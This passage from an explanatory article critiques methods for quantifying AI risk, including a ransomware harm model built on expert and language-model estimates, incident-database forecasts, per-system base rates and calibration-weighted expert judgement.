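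The estimate of the number of gangs starts from LockBit, a criminal group that rented its ransomware to about 190 "affiliates", who carried out the attacks. Murray and colleagues assumed 150 affiliates for each of the three largest groups and 50 for each of five others, or 700 in total. To keep only those that match the scenario, they assumed that about 200 are gangs of ten and that 40% of those attack companies of this size. Estimates of the share of attacks that combine theft with encryption ranged from 30% to 96%, partly because the sources measured different things, and the team chose 40%. They also used Sophos's figure that 29% of attacks start with a software flaw. Applying all these shares leaves about ten gangs.

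Nobody publishes counts of failed attacks, so the team estimated the number of attempts. They got 150 a year from a gang's working hours, 350 from records of past victims, and 400 from the income a gang might need to stay together. They settled on 200, giving most weight to the first figure.

The second figure appears to mix up its units. It is based on three to four successful attacks a year per person, or about 35 for a gang of ten, divided by a success rate of 10% to give 350 attempts. But three of the four records behind it count victims per affiliate, which the model defines as a whole gang. With three to four successes per gang, the same calculation gives about 35 attempts. Using 35 in the model instead of 200 would lower the expected harm from $102 million to $18 million a year.

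The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, such as gaining administrator rights and copying data out of the network. Murray and colleagues based each estimate on security surveys and typical defences, but the surveys rarely measure the probability itself. The researchers chose 50% for running malicious code on the victim's computers, with a range from 20% to 90%. Small errors compound over nine steps. If every true probability were a tenth lower than the estimate, the overall chance of success would be 2.5% instead of 6.4%.

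The team also checked its ransom estimate against a reported total. If everyone in this type of crime earned as much as these gangs, ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million a year, close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. This makes the ransom estimate more plausible, but ransoms are only a fifth of the modelled harm, and the check relies on the same assumed number of criminals.

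### From benchmark scores to attack rates

Murray and colleagues next estimated how AI changes each input, using two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking-contest puzzles) and BountyBench (40 flaws from real software). They asked experts how many gangs there would be, and how often each attack step would succeed, if criminals had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. No data connect benchmark scores to crime. The team even tied the size of the ransom to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve encryption, though they conceded that the two are probably not closely related.

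The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware model alone required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons. For the other eight risk models, the team asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary experts, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. One human expert then checked for implausible answers.

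The language model also estimated the ransomware scenario. For criminals with the best AI of October 2025, the most likely value of the expected annual harm was $103 million, but the 5th percentile was $8.8 million and the 95th was $1.75 billion, about 200 times as much. All four terms contributed about equally to this uncertainty, so better data on just one of them would leave most of it.

Human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase the harm were far higher than the language model's, in some cases over ten times as high. The language model's probability estimates were on average within 6% of the human ones, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. Probabilities cannot exceed 100%, while estimates of quantities have no such limit, so the disagreement is largest for the numbers that most resemble a failure frequency.

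In two of the nine scenarios, the estimates implied that the best current AI made attackers less dangerous. The language model's written reasons mention that unreliable tools could slow criminals down, but part of the drop comes from the shape of the ranges. For quantities, the team calculated the mean as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

Suppose a quantity's original range is 1 to 40, with a most likely value of 10 and a mean of 13.5. If the language model keeps 10 as the most likely value but gives a range of 5 to 15, the mean falls to 10 and the expected harm drops by about a quarter. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions but consider them useful for comparing risks. A narrower range can distort those comparisons too, because the estimates with and without AI came from different sources.

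### Can language models replace experts?

Language models can produce many estimates quickly. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected 3,220 valid answers in one day by putting a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers to hundreds of models and settings. It analysed answers from 241 models.

These 3,220 answers are not independent. Developers train many models on similar text, some of which probably discusses the same surveys, so the models, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, provide far less information than the same number of independent sources would. Agreement among Murray and colleagues' five simulated experts is also weak evidence, because all five were the same model with different instructions. Their answers varied less than the human experts' answers, which could reflect either real agreement or a lack of variety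 among the simulated experts.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which language models' ratings of future scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and had a positive bias. Even close agreement with people would show only that a language model can imitate expert opinion, which could itself be wrong about, for example, the number of ransomware gangs.

### A framework without measured inputs

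*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* takes a more general approach, which would suit anything from trading software to medical AI. It multiplies the probability of failure and the probability of resulting harm by the average loss when harm occurs:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E(S | H).

A is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. Separating the first two terms is useful because different people control them. Developers can make failures rarer, while the company using the system can add human checks.

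The Knight Capital example shows how the results depend on the inputs. The paper assumes that closer human oversight would have lowered the probability of harm from 0.9 to 0.15, and the expected loss to $74 million. It assumes that better testing would have lowered the probability of failure from 0.98 to 0.1, and the expected loss to $45 million. Testing therefore looks like the better investment, but there is no evidence for choosing 0.1 over 0.2. With 0.2, the expected loss would have been $90 million, and oversight would have looked better.

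The formula also assumes that the probability of failure does not depend on the level of automation. The paper acknowledges that this can be false, since companies may test highly automated systems more thoroughly or use them for so many decisions that unusual cases come up more often. It proposes starting from base rates for each field and updating them as companies record incidents.

### Forecasting reports

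One forecasting project took its numbers directly from AIID and projected that the database could record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year within five years, or annual growth of 43% to 62%. The forecasters used Poisson regression, a method for predicting counts. They assumed that the expected number of incidents grows by a constant percentage each year, but allowed for a change in growth around 2021. They also gave recent years more weight.

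To test the method, they trained it on earlier years and compared its predictions for 2022 to 2024 with the actual counts. It did not beat a simple average of recent years every time, but it did much better in 2024, when the count rose sharply. This is a reasonable test of how well the method predicts the size of the database. It cannot test predictions of harm, because the number of recorded incidents is the product of several things:

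recorded incidents = use × harms per use × share of harms recorded.

The table shows four ways, with invented figures, in which the count could rise sixfold.

| Use | Harms per use | Share recorded | Recorded incidents | Actual harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 6 | unchanged | unchanged | × 6 | × 6 |
| × 3 | unchanged | × 2 | × 6 | × 3 |
| × 4 | halved | × 3 | × 6 | × 2 |
| × 3 | × 4 | halved | × 6 | × 12 |

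All four cases would confirm the forecast equally well, though actual harm would double in one case and grow twelvefold in another. The forecasters accept that they are predicting recorded incidents, and they plan to use media coverage to estimate how reporting changes. The forecast could help AIID decide how many editors it needs, but regulators should not use it to estimate how many people AI will harm.

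### A rate from 50 incidents

The most direct way to get a base rate from AIID is to divide its count by a guess at the exposure. *Incident Database Integration*, an online guide to estimating the risks of delegating work to AI, does this for chatbots. Its figures are best read as a hypothetical example. Suppose that AIID lists 50 chatbot incidents over two years, during which companies run about 10,000 chatbots. The rate is then

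50 ÷ (10,000 × 2) = 0.0025, or 0.25% per system-year.

The guide gives 0.19% to 0.33% as a 90% interval, although these limits match the 95% Poisson interval for 50 events. The interval reflects only chance variation in the count.

The guide then advises multiplying by 5 to 20 to allow for unreported incidents, which gives 1.25% to 5% per system-year. The lower figure is almost four times the top of the original interval, so if the advice is right, the true rate is above that interval.

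The number of chatbots is also a guess. If it could be anywhere from 3,000 to 30,000, the rate is between 0.083% and 0.83% before correcting for under-reporting, and between 0.4% and 17% after. The upper end of the corrected range is 40 times the lower end, whereas the upper limit of the published interval is less than twice its lower limit.

A system-year is also a poor unit here because it counts a shop's delivery assistant the same as a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. The correction for under-reporting is no better supported. Elsewhere the guide estimates that only 1% to 5% of incidents involving companies' internal tools become public, which would require multiplying the number of public incidents by 20 to 100, but it cites no study for any of these rates. It would be more honest to report the wide range and describe the unreported share as an assumption.

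### Structured expert judgement

If experts have to supply the numbers, one way to make their guesses more reliable is to ask them calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know but the experts do not. Suppose each expert answers 20 of these questions with ranges they are 90% sure contain the true answer. One expert's ranges contain it 18 times, as expected. Another's contain it only ten times. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly less than once in 100,000 tests, so the second expert is clearly overconfident.

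The organisers can then use performance weights, which give more influence to experts who did well. If the first expert expects 100 attacks a year and the second expects 500, a simple average is 300. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the estimate is

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 500 = 180.

The weights should also reward narrow ranges, since an expert could always be right by answering "between zero and a billion".

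SaferAI used some of these techniques. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which experts make estimates alone, then discuss and revise them. The organisers give the experts practice questions and any available base rates. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, question the experts' reasoning. The experts record their reasons and give a range for every estimate. But the ransomware model gave each expert's estimates equal weight, however well calibrated the expert was.

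Larger panels do not solve this problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries how severe the harm from various AI risks might be over five years. Participants qualified with at least two years of relevant experience or three substantial research contributions. These requirements are sensible but do not show whether someone can estimate probabilities.

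There is little evidence yet on how accurately structured judgement predicts harm from AI. Murray and colleagues could test only whether experts who disagreed with the group also gave wider ranges, as people aware that they could be wrong might. The correlation between disagreement and range width averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. This is a measure of consistency rather than accuracy, and the team notes that all nine experts could be far from the truth. One expert gave the same estimate for easy and difficult benchmark tasks, and another gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing.

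These estimates will be hard to check against later outcomes. Jackson and colleagues note that reports of past damage differ widely between sources, so even a model of known attacks is hard to check. As criminals adopt AI for routine work, researchers will also find it harder to observe attacks without AI, which they need for comparison. Calibration questions about past ransom payments can identify overconfident experts, but someone who knows the past well may still be poor at predicting what criminals will do with a new AI system.

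### The case for and against explicit guesses

Murray and colleagues argue that publishing numbers lets experts see where they disagree. Their appendix supports this, since anyone can follow its calculation of 350 attempts a year and notice the possible confusion between people and gangs. The Dutch hose value, by contrast, stayed in use for decades partly because its source was so hard to find. A company that calls the risk "moderate" also relies on guesses, but nobody can check them.

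A figure such as 0.25% per system-year also looks like a measurement, and people who copy it into another document may not mention that its denominator was a guess. This risk is greater when rules call for risk models without defining what counts as a good one. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what those are. A developer could therefore present an expert's guess as a calculated frequency, and regulators would have no agreed standard for rejecting it.

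Explicit guesses are still better than hidden ones, as long as they are reported with their ranges and reasons. They are most useful when a decision would be the same across the whole range. Suppose a safeguard would prevent half of the harm in the ransomware model. If it costs $1 million a year, it is worth buying even at the low estimate of $8.8 million. If it costs $100 million, it is worth buying at $1.75 billion but not at the most likely value of $103 million, so the model isn't enough to decide until better data replace the guesses.
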